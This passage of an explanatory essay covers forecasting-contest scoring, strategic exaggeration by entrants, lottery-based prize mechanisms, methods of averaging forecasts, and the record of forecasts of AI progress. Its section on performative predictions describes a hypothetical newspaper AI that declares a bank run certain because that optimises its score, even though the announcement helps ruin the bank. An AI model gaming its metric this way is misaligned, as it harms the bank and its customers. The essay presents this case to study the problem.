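Himmelstein and colleagues tested how well a person's early record predicted their accuracy on later questions. Once about 20 questions had resolved, the record predicted accuracy better than intelligence tests and other personal traits did. After 80, predictions based on the item response model explained 57% of the lasting differences between forecasters, compared with 34% for predictions based on simple average scores. In a separate test on later questions, however, the model did not do significantly better than a simpler method that adjusted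 only for difficulty and timing. Atanasov and Himmelstein think item response models are most useful when most people answer most of the questions.

A shared bet can also distort these models' estimates. The models normally assume that, once skill is accounted for, luck on one question is unrelated to luck on another. After a fast year in the example above, such a model would rate the optimist as highly skilled and the AI questions as excellent tests of skill.

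### What to report beside the rank

The easiest improvement is to print each person's raw score next to their rank, along with the median score and the score for answering 50% on every question. Readers could then see whether someone at the 90th percentile scored much better than the median, and whether the whole group did badly.

A skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline forecast:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

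A positive skill score means the forecaster beat the baseline. In the Metaculus tournament where most questions resolved no, a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.18 would have had a skill score of 0.28 against a baseline of always answering 50%, but −0.125 against a baseline of always answering 20%. For AI questions, a natural baseline is that current trends continue. Organisers should set the baseline before the contest opens, so that nobody can choose one afterwards to make a score look better.

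MacKay warns of two problems with skill scores. First, dividing by a baseline's score can make the result improper, unless the baseline gives every outcome the same probability. Subtracting the baseline's score instead avoids this. Second, scores can't be compared fairly between contests whose events have different frequencies. If it rains on half of all days in one town and a tenth of days in another, a forecaster who always gives the local frequency has a Brier score of 0.25 in the first and 0.09 in the second. Improving the Brier score by 0.01 therefore adds 0.04 to the skill score in the wet town and 0.11 in the dry one.

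Organisers could also put an interval around each rank. They would draw questions at random from the contest, allowing repeats, then recalculate everyone's rank, and do this thousands of times. The range that covers 95% of a person's results shows how much their rank depends on the particular mix of questions. If results on some questions are correlated, organisers need to draw whole groups of those questions at a time, or the intervals will be much too narrow. Suppose one entrant leads another by an average of 0.05 per question, and the difference between them typically varies by 0.15 from one question to the next. Over 50 independent questions, the margin of error is about ±0.04, so the lead looks real. If the differences on each pair of questions instead have a correlation of 0.2, the margin is about ±0.14, and the lead could easily be luck.

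In a contest on many subjects, organisers can keep a group of linked AI questions from deciding the result by giving the whole group the weight of one or two questions. That won't help if every question is about AI, because reweighting can't add information. Organisers of an AI-only contest would do better to include questions on which forecasters can disagree even if they expect the same pace of progress, such as which company will lead or whether coding scores will rise faster than mathematics scores. They would also need to combine results from several years, since each year provides only about one test of whether a forecaster judged the pace correctly.

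## Do prizes and high stakes distort the forecasts?

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But most contests reward whoever has the highest total score, so an entrant who wants that reward should care about the chance of finishing first. The forecasts that maximize that chance can be very different from the entrant's honest ones.

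*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. One thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other thinks 90%. Suppose the first forecaster knows that her rival will report 90%. If she honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% raises that chance to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

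Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.16 to about 0.18, but quadruples her chance of winning. Her rival could respond with an even higher forecast.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating someone else. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 100%, which can make them look overconfident even if they are well calibrated. Some of the overconfidence in Minsky's contest may have been deliberate, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

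### Entrants who gambled

Kupyn won the 2022 ACX contest with a bet on a Russian invasion of Ukraine. He told Astral Codex Ten that he estimated his chance of winning as the probability that his predictions were accurate, divided by the density of competitors with similar predictions. This method favours outcomes that few other people expect. On the questions he thought an invasion would affect, he gave higher forecasts than he would have given for each question alone, because coming last was no worse for him than coming second. His entry is therefore a poor guide to what he believed about inflation or share prices.

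Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished 8th, was a research analyst at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that tries to predict the future of AI. In the space for a pseudonym, he told the organisers that he had made his forecasts overconfident on purpose, which slightly lowered his expected score, and that they might want to exclude him from their analysis. According to the entry form, dishonest answers offered no strategic advantage. Stein-Perlman called this "totally false", since he cared only about his chance of doing very well. Alexander had promised the winner "eternal glory", which was apparently enough to distort Stein-Perlman's forecasts, though he said he would have been honest if Alexander had asked.

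Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, did this more systematically. In 2017 he won a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, in which entrants estimated each team's chance of winning every possible pairing in a US college basketball tournament. The top five won prizes, and according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, he beat more than 440 competitors. In his explanation, reprinted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he built one model of the games and another of his rivals' entries, training the second on entries from 2015. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times and looked for the pair of entries that most often put him in the top five.

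Landgraf estimated that his honest forecasts would have given him a 15% chance of a prize, and the optimised pair of entries gave him a 25% chance. Some of that gain may have come simply from having two different entries.

All three men did well, and people who gambled and lost are less likely to be asked about their methods. The three men's accounts are good evidence that some strong forecasters misreport, but not of how many do.

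### Do more questions solve the problem?

Forecasters can sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs even when a contest has many questions, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, the best forecaster gains by reporting less confidence than she has. Many people have assumed that exaggeration stops helping once a contest has enough questions. Aldous, for example, wrote that honesty is best in the long run.

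Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of every event, which is always 10% or 90%, while her rivals know nothing and answer 50%. If she reports the true probabilities, she beats them as long as the less likely outcome happens in fewer than 30% of the events. If she reports 30% or 70% instead, she beats them as long as it happens in fewer than 40%. This worsens her expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13 but makes her more likely to beat her rivals.

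Monroe and colleagues show that this kind of incentive persists no matter how many events there are, but it can be very weak. With 32 independent events, the honest forecaster would have a more than 99.9% chance of beating rivals who all answer 50%. Hedging would matter more if the events had a common cause, because many surprising outcomes could then occur together.

They also found that two forecasters of similar skill stay roughly honest when competing against each other, if each is unsure enough about the other's answers. They expect exaggeration to return in a larger field, because each good forecaster has to beat the best of all the others. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard during a contest, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport.

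Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, studied contests in which a huge number of entrants hold the same beliefs and care only about winning. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, everyone answers 0 or 100% to every question. If a single event has a 70% chance of happening, about 70% of the entrants say that it certainly will and the rest say that it certainly won't. The winners are merely lucky, so the probability can't be inferred from their forecasts, but it can be inferred almost exactly from the share of all entrants who answer 100%.

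This result holds only if there are more entrants than possible combinations of outcomes, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no question. The 508 entrants in 2022 were enough for at most eight such questions, but they answered 71. How people should behave in such a contest is an open problem.

### Picking the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic formula for choosing a contest's winner can make honest forecasting strictly better than every alternative. A deterministic formula always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes.

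On a single yes-or-no question, with everyone else's forecasts fixed, any probability an entrant gives has one of four results: she wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. She can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must give the same result, and an honest forecast can't always be strictly better than every other. More questions add more possible results, but the number remains finite.

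Their alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), picks the winner at random but gives better forecasters better odds. For a single event, the organiser first grades everyone with a proper scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. All n entrants start with an equal chance of winning, and the organiser then adjusts each chance according to how the entrant's score compares with everyone else's:

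chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The chances always add up to 1, and the organiser draws the winner accordingly.

In the example with two forecasters, suppose both are honest and the event happens. The first scores 0.96 and the second 0.99, so the first has a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.99), or 48.5%. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and 0.19, and her chance is 58.5%. The table compares her honest forecast with the exaggerated one, using her own belief of 80% for the overall chances:

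| Her report | Ordinary contest, overall | ELF if the event happens | ELF if it doesn't | ELF, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

Exaggerating now lowers her chance of winning the prize. As with the peer score, she can't change the part that depends on her rival, so honesty gives her the best odds. Her appetite for risk doesn't matter, because she either gets the prize or doesn't.

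The drawback is that accuracy has little influence on who wins. In a contest with n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. With 500 entrants, a perfect forecaster would have at most a 0.4% chance, compared with 0.2% for the average entrant. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other truthful method picks the better of two forecasters more often when they predict a single event.

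ELF also can't use the ordinary log score, because that score has no lower limit and so could produce negative probabilities. This is a drawback for questions about rare events, where Metaculus prefers log scores.

### One lottery for each question

With several questions, ELF averages each person's chances of winning across them and draws one winner. Forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs even if the questions are closely linked, but the limit of 2/n still applies.

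Witkowski and colleagues therefore designed a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Organisers could also rank everyone by lotteries won. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of finishing first approaches 100%.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, proved that a contest designed to make honesty the best strategy can need more than (n/4) × log n questions to reliably pick a near-best forecaster from n entrants. For 500 entrants, that is nearly 800 questions. An ordinary contest needs far fewer if everyone is honest, because the number grows only with log n. The paper also proposes a compromise that adds random noise when choosing the winner. This needs about as few questions as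 an ordinary contest, but entrants are only approximately honest.

I-ELF makes honest forecasting the best strategy only if forecasters' beliefs are independent across questions. Learning how one question turned out, or what others forecast on it, must not change what they expect on the rest. AI questions often fail this condition, since a surprisingly high score on one benchmark is a reason to expect high scores on others.

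In the earlier example of fast and slow years, an entrant thinks both kinds of year are equally likely, so her honest forecast for every threshold is 50%. Suppose most of her rivals are pessimists. She may expect them to win so many lotteries in a slow year that one more win for her would rarely decide the prize. If an extra win is twice as likely to be decisive in a fast year, she should give the fast year twice as much weight, and a forecast of about 57% gives her the best chance of the prize.

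Organisers of an AI contest could use plain ELF and accept that the prize would go almost at random. They would lose less by doing so than organisers with many independent questions, because no contest can reliably identify the best forecaster from questions that are copies of one another.

When they wrote *WOMAC* (2025), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, including Karger, knew of no meaningful competition that had used either I-ELF or the compromise with added noise. They think organisers dislike leaving the choice of winner to chance. They propose a deterministic contest that scores people against an estimate of an event's true probability instead of its outcome. The estimate combines the other entrants' forecasts, giving more weight to entrants who did well. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% gets a terrible score in an ordinary contest. The proposed method might instead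 compare the 6% with an estimate of 4%.

In tests on real forecasting data, this method predicted people's accuracy on further questions better than ordinary scoring did. But Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that it makes people forecast honestly, and their model assumes that the questions are independent. In a contest full of AI questions, many answers may depend on the pace of progress, so entrants who merely guessed that pace correctly could set the standard for judging everyone else.

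A simpler option is to pay everyone according to their score, which would restore the incentive to be honest. But Witkowski and colleagues point out that one large prize attracts more publicity and is easier to administer. Netflix drew a lot of attention by offering $1 million for the best predictions of its users' film ratings, and many small payments would probably have drawn less.

### Exaggeration may help the average

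People who only want a good consensus forecast may have less reason to worry. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lichtendahl and others, which found that in one model, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Each forecaster in the model has some shared and some private information. Honest forecasters all use the shared information, so their average gives it too much weight. Competitors who want to stand out rely more on their private information, which can correct the imbalance.

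Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages in practice and can take advantage of honest reports. The benefit also depends on entrants exaggerating what they privately know. If many entrants make the same dramatic bet because few others seem to have made it, their average will move towards that bet even if they have no private knowledge.

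### When people act on the forecasts

Higher stakes could improve forecasts by making people work harder, but the ACX contests provide little evidence that extra work helps. Kupyn did no research, because he finds that a few minutes of it usually makes his forecasts worse, and he won. In 2023 the typical entrant did no better in the track that allowed unlimited research. Both are weak evidence about what a well-paid team could do in a month. Some of the extra effort may also go into strategy, as Landgraf's did when he modelled his rivals.

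A high rank can bring rewards other than money. The Good Judgment Project paid for its superforecasters to travel to a conference, and recruiters use Kaggle's results to find people to hire.

Outside contests, some people gain more from what their audience believes than from being right. An AI company may find it easier to raise money if investors expect rapid progress. A researcher may get more attention for predicting a disaster than for calling it unlikely, and a well-known sceptic may lose followers by changing their mind. Such people can be sincere, but a contest score gives them little reason to resist these pressures, especially when they predict distant events, because the attention comes immediately and the forecast may not be scored for decades.

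A forecast that people act on can also change the outcome. Researchers call such forecasts performative. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most research on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when they do, proper scoring rules can reward experts for using their predictions to manipulate the world.

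Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the published forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts are self-fulfilling, in that the chance of a run ends up equal to the published number: 10%, 60% and 90%. All three are honest, and the formula gives their expected Brier scores, along with that of a fourth forecast:

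| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. That forecast slightly overstates the probability of a run, but it makes the outcome more predictable, so a system optimized only for its Brier score would help to ruin the bank.

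Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when a forecast can influence the outcome it predicts, the forecast with the best expected score is, under fairly general conditions, almost never exactly honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can make the error as small as desired, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. But these rules are impractical because they make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this for every situation. These results come from theory and toy models, so they don't show how much published AI forecasts affect events.

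A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If experts announced a 30% chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack, governments and companies might take precautions that cut the chance to 5%. The forecast would then probably score poorly even though it was useful. Organisers could ask for two forecasts, one assuming the precautions are taken and one assuming they aren't. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because only one of the two can be scored, and experts may skew their answers to influence whether decision makers take the precautions. One proposal is for decision makers to choose partly at random, but few would do that with a serious threat.

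The danger depends on how much influence one forecaster has. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader in a prediction market is small, the price should settle close to a self-fulfilling forecast, because nobody can gain much by trying to steer events. A single entry among thousands in a public contest has even less influence, but a famous expert or an AI system that millions of people consult could have a great deal.

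## When does averaging forecasts help?

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that differ between forecasters, but not errors they share. For the Brier score, we can calculate the exact gain from averaging with a few lines of algebra.

### How much a mean gains

Suppose several people forecast the same event. Let q be one person's forecast, m the mean of all the forecasts, and y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. A person's error is their distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome:

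q − y = (q − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(q − y)² = (q − m)² + 2(q − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average each term over all the forecasters. The left side becomes the average individual Brier score. The first term on the right becomes the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how much people disagree. The middle term disappears, because the distances above the mean exactly offset the distances below it. The last term is the Brier score of the mean forecast. Rearranging gives

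Brier score of the mean = average individual Brier score − variance of the forecasts

The three GPT-4 forecasts of 10%, 30% and 80% had an average Brier score of 0.447. They differ from their mean of 40% by 30, 10 and 40 percentage points, so their variance is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.16)/3 = 0.087. Subtracting the variance from the average score gives 0.360, the Brier score of the mean forecast. If OpenAI hadn't released GPT-4 that year, the average score would have been 0.247 and the mean forecast's score 0.160, which is also a gain of 0.087.

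When forecasts are scored by squared error, the mean forecast's error equals the average individual error minus the variance of the forecasts. Variance is never negative, so the mean can't do worse than the average individual score. The variance also doesn't depend on the outcome, so anyone who has the forecasts can calculate the gain from averaging before the question resolves.

Now suppose the forecasts had been 5%, 10% and 15%:

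| Forecasts | Average individual score | Variance | Score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 80% | 0.447 | 0.087 | 0.360 |
| 5%, 10%, 15% | 0.8117 | 0.0017 | 0.81 |

In the second group, averaging removes almost none of the error, because all three people thought the event was unlikely and no average of their forecasts can be higher than 15%. Asking a thousand more people who think the same way wouldn't help. Until the question resolves, no one can tell whether close agreement means that everyone knows the answer or that everyone has made the same mistake.

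### Beating most people without being accurate

The identity guarantees that the mean forecast matches or beats the forecasters' average score, but on a single question it often doesn't beat most of them. If three people say 5%, 10% and 15%, the mean of 10% beats one, ties with one and loses to one. The mean's advantage builds up over many questions, because someone who is on the right side of it on one question will often be on the wrong side on the next.

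Suppose a contest has 50 independent questions about events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Every entrant is too pessimistic and answers either 15% or 45% at random on each question, so the mean of a large field is about 30%. The mean's expected Brier score is 0.25 + (0.30 − 0.50)² = 0.29, while a typical entrant's is 0.3125. If half the events happen, the mean will beat about 83% of the entrants.

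That is within the range for the crowd averages in the ACX contests. Yet anyone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25 and easily beat this consensus. The consensus ranks high because the entrants' individual errors differ, but its rank doesn't measure the 20-point error they share. A consensus forecast of AI progress could therefore outscore most individual forecasters and still be far too low or too high.

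### Ways of combining forecasts

Organisers can combine the same forecasts in several ways. The table applies five rules to the forecasts of 10%, 30% and 80%:

| Rule | Formula | Result | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of the forecasts / number of forecasts | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median | the middle forecast | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean of odds | nth root of the product of all n people's odds, converted back to a probability | 37% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
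| Weighting by past accuracy | sum of (weight × forecast), with weights that add up to 1 | 48% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Extremized mean, with a = 2 | mᵃ / (mᵃ + (1 − m)ᵃ) | 31% | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Choosing between the rules requires results from many questions, or some knowledge of how the forecasters' errors arise. On any one question, the highest forecast scores best if the event happens and the lowest scores best if it doesn't, so the scores in the table don't show which rule is best.

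The median protects a consensus from typing errors, jokes and wild overconfidence. If the person who said 80% had said 99%, the mean would have risen to 46% and the median would have stayed at 30%. But the median would also have stayed at 30% even if that person had good private information. In the 2023 ACX contest, one reader calculated that the median entry did slightly better than the mean entry, which is mild evidence for using the median with a large public field.

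The third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds for 10%, 30% and 80% are 0.11, 0.43 and 4. Their product is 0.19, its cube root is 0.58, and odds of 0.58 correspond to a probability of 37%. If the event happens, the three individuals' log scores average −1.243 and the combined forecast scores −1.007, a gain of 0.236. The gain is the same if the event doesn't happen, as it is when the mean is scored with the Brier score.

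The choice between these rules matters a lot for rare events. If three people give probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the mean is 3.7%, but the geometric mean of odds and the median are both about 1%. The highest forecast largely determines the mean. The geometric mean of odds gives a tenfold disagreement about the same weight at 0.1% as at 1%, but a single answer of exactly 0% makes it zero. Contest evidence barely distinguishes the rules. In 2022, Neyman's odds-based method ranked one percentile above the simple average, and it included a further adjustment.

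Weighting by past accuracy gives more influence to people with better records. A simple version makes each weight proportional to 1 divided by the person's past Brier score. If the people who said 10%, 30% and 80% had past scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, their weights would be 22%, 33% and 44%, and the weighted average would be 48%. Swapping the first and last scores would lower the average to 32%, so a noisy record can change the consensus a lot.

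An organiser can also average only the forecasts of a chosen group. In the ACX contest, averages of superforecasters outscored averages of everyone. But identifying superforecasters takes a large tournament, and in a contest about AI, the top forecasters might have scored well mostly because they guessed the pace of progress correctly.

### Why push an average away from 50%?

Extremizing means moving a consensus forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. It can be justified when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence.

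Suppose three people each think an event has a 50% chance of happening. Each then learns something the others don't know and raises their forecast to 70%. The mean is 70%, but someone who knew all three things would be more confident. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. Extremizing the mean with a = 3 gives the same answer.

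If all three had read the same article, 70% would already be right, and the correct value of a would be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which organisers usually don't know. They can estimate a from earlier questions, but that estimate may not be right for a different subject.

Random errors can be a second reason to extremize a mean. Someone who ought to say 95% can be at most 5 points too high but as much as 95 points too low, so random errors tend to pull the mean towards the middle of the scale. They affect the median less.

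There is some evidence that consensus forecasts are too cautious at the extremes. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* grouped Metaculus questions by the community's forecast and counted how many resolved yes. Events the community considered very unlikely happened less often than forecast, and events it considered nearly certain happened more often. Extremizing would correct both errors.

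*AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a language model with a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. Platt scaling improved the model's score to 0.0934, which put it ahead of the crowd. This method multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one constant and adds another, and extremizing is the special case in which the added constant is zero. However, the questions had resolved before the test, and information about the answers can leak into tests of this kind.

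Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots in Metaculus tournaments combine several forecasts and then recalibrate the result. They also limit how high or low their forecasts can go, which reduces how much a confident error can hurt a log score.

### When extremizing makes things worse

Extremizing assumes that a low consensus is low for good reasons. The people who said 5%, 10% and 15% had a mean of 10%. With a = 2, extremizing reduces it to

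0.10² / (0.10² + 0.90²) = 1.2%

If the true chance was 30%, all three forecasts were too low, and the adjustment moves the consensus further from the truth, from 10% to 1.2%. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.29. If the event happens, the log score falls from −2.3 to −4.4. The adjustment improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is below 5.6%, the midpoint between 1.2% and 10%.

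The formula also assumes a starting point of 50%, which can be badly wrong for unusual events. Suppose three people all start at 10%, because similar things have happened about a tenth of the time, and each then finds separate evidence that raises their forecast to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so someone who had all three pieces would forecast 56%. Extremizing the mean of 20% with a = 3 instead gives 1.5%, even though all three people found evidence that the event was more likely.

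A better method would move the consensus away from the forecasters' shared starting point. Neyman did something similar in 2022 by moving the average away from the forecast that Alexander had shown everyone. This is harder when nobody has published a starting point and the forecasters disagree about which past events are similar. Questions about whether an AI system will do something for the first time often have both problems. Organisers who don't know the starting point would be safer not adjusting a low consensus.

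### A million consensus forecasts

Extremizing every consensus makes sense only if consensus forecasts are generally too close to 50%. Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, and colleagues published relevant evidence in PNAS in October 2026. They examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years, twelve subject areas and horizons from a few hours to several years.

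Overall, the consensus was well calibrated. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the study's abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). This held on all four platforms and in many subject areas. *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the study, found that good calibration appeared early, when little information was available.

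According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate as the event approached, mostly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Good early calibration therefore doesn't imply that the forecasts were very informative.

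The study also found that the platforms consistently overstated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and understated the chances of those involving elections. Gilead told Globes, in *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, that security events to which the markets gave a 75% chance happened only about 63% of the time. Extremizing with a = 2 would have raised those forecasts to 90%.

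Gilead said that individual errors cancel only if people aren't colluding and aren't too much alike. He also said that forecasters were more accurate about war than about peace, probably because people want peace and this affects their judgement even when they have money at stake. If he is right, adding more traders with the same hope would not remove the error.

For technology, NEWSru.co.il reports the direction of the error but not its size, and it doesn't give a separate result for AI. The bias may come partly from questions about whether a product will launch by a certain date, since launches often slip. Lowering every AI forecast on this basis would be a mistake. The AI Digest survey's forecasts of AI companies' revenue, for example, turned out much too low. Good overall calibration doesn't settle whether AI forecasts need adjusting, because about 80% of the questions in the study concerned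 sport and economics, and errors in opposite directions can offset each other in an overall figure.

According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied 2,500 prediction markets and concluded that they were much less accurate than their supporters claim. Polymarket did worst, followed by Kalshi. Clinton and Huang also suggested that prediction markets encourage herd behaviour. When traders copy each other, a price can reflect far fewer independent judgements than there are traders.

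The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Gilead and colleagues' main result concerns calibration across a huge range of questions, and markets can be well calibrated overall even when many individual prices are poor. For AI forecasts, the PNAS study gives a reason to take a consensus seriously on ordinary, quickly settled questions, but not a reason to extremize it by default.

### When a bigger team does worse

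Metaculus compares AI forecasting bots with its Pro Forecasters in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Bots and Pros answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* says the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In the summer 2026 tournament, Metaculus combined bots into teams of different sizes and scored each team against a team of ten Pros. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

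*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, too close to the Pros' performance to tell the two apart (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten.

*What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* explains that the scores are a version of the peer score that uses forecasts from one set moment. Each team is compared only with the other team. On a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, a score of −12.08 corresponds to a forecast of 62%, and −0.26 to 69.8%.

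The averaging identity shows how a bigger team can do worse. Suppose an event happens after three good forecasters have said 70%, 80% and 90%. Their mean is 80%, with a Brier score of 0.04. Three weaker forecasters who said 40%, 50% and 60% now join the team:

| Team | Average individual score | Variance | Score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three good forecasters | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| All six | 0.152 | 0.029 | 0.123 |

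The new members make the team more diverse, and the variance of its forecasts rises more than fourfold. But the average individual score worsens by much more than the variance rises. New members improve the mean forecast only when they increase the variance by more than they increase the average individual error.

Adding similar forecasters to a team adds little disagreement. The formula for the effective number of questions also works for people or bots, with r as the correlation between their errors. With r = 0.5, ten bots are equivalent to 1.8 independent bots, and 274 are equivalent to 2.0. The extra 264 bots would add almost no diversity, so if they were even modestly less skilled than the first ten, the larger team would do worse.

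The value of 0.5 is again an illustration, but there are reasons to expect bots to make similar errors. Many rely on the same few language models and read the same news. According to Metaculus, 62 of the 173 entrants in its spring 2026 tournament were its own bots, which probably share much of their design.

The gap between the summer teams is large, at nearly 12 points, but some of it could be due to choosing the members in hindsight. If the same questions determined both which bots made the top ten and how the team scored, luck would have raised the smaller team's score. A fair test would choose the members on one set of questions and score them on another.

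Giving bots more varied evidence may help more than adding bots. In its review of several seasons, Metaculus found that winning bots used an average of about 1.7 distinct research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others. No single search provider had a consistent advantage. This is only a correlation, and the builders of winning bots may be more careful in general. But it fits the arithmetic of averaging, because a new source can correct an error that all the existing bots share.

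## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, forecasters have usually expected AI systems' benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. But one survey came close on several benchmarks for 2025, and some crowds overestimated growth in computing power, research papers or public concern about AI. The record is also short. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

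### Early contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

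Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% when the contest opened to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored 68%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the range forecasters thought possible. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast, but recognition of images altered to fool the systems improved more slowly than forecast.

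Bad luck made the MATH forecast look worse, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. Hypermind's software may also have contributed, since it sometimes limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, the team that did well in the 2023 ACX contest, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores without that limit. The team gave about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by then, and AI systems reached that score four years early.

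A year later, the best MATH score was 69.6%. Steinhardt had by then published his own forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus' consensus was about as accurate. Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU for the second time. Steinhardt had warned publicly that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining the methods behind two existing models should already give about 74%.

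The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of questions, the Metaculus AI Progress tournament. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Because the answers were numbers, he used a version of the log score that gives zero for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range and higher scores for better forecasts. The consensus forecast beat the even spread on about 70% of questions and averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus. The AI questions may have been harder, but the tournament's cash prizes evidently didn't make up for that.

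Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of the forecasting questions had much to do with AI progress. Some were about a list of supercomputers that mostly run simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

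When the consensus was too optimistic, the outcome usually fell below its 10th percentile rather than between its 10th and 50th. Questions with more forecasters didn't get better forecasts. Prieto suggests that even the smallest crowds, of around 25 people, already gained most of the benefit of averaging. Errors that all the forecasters shared could also explain this.

### Superforecasters and experts in the XPT

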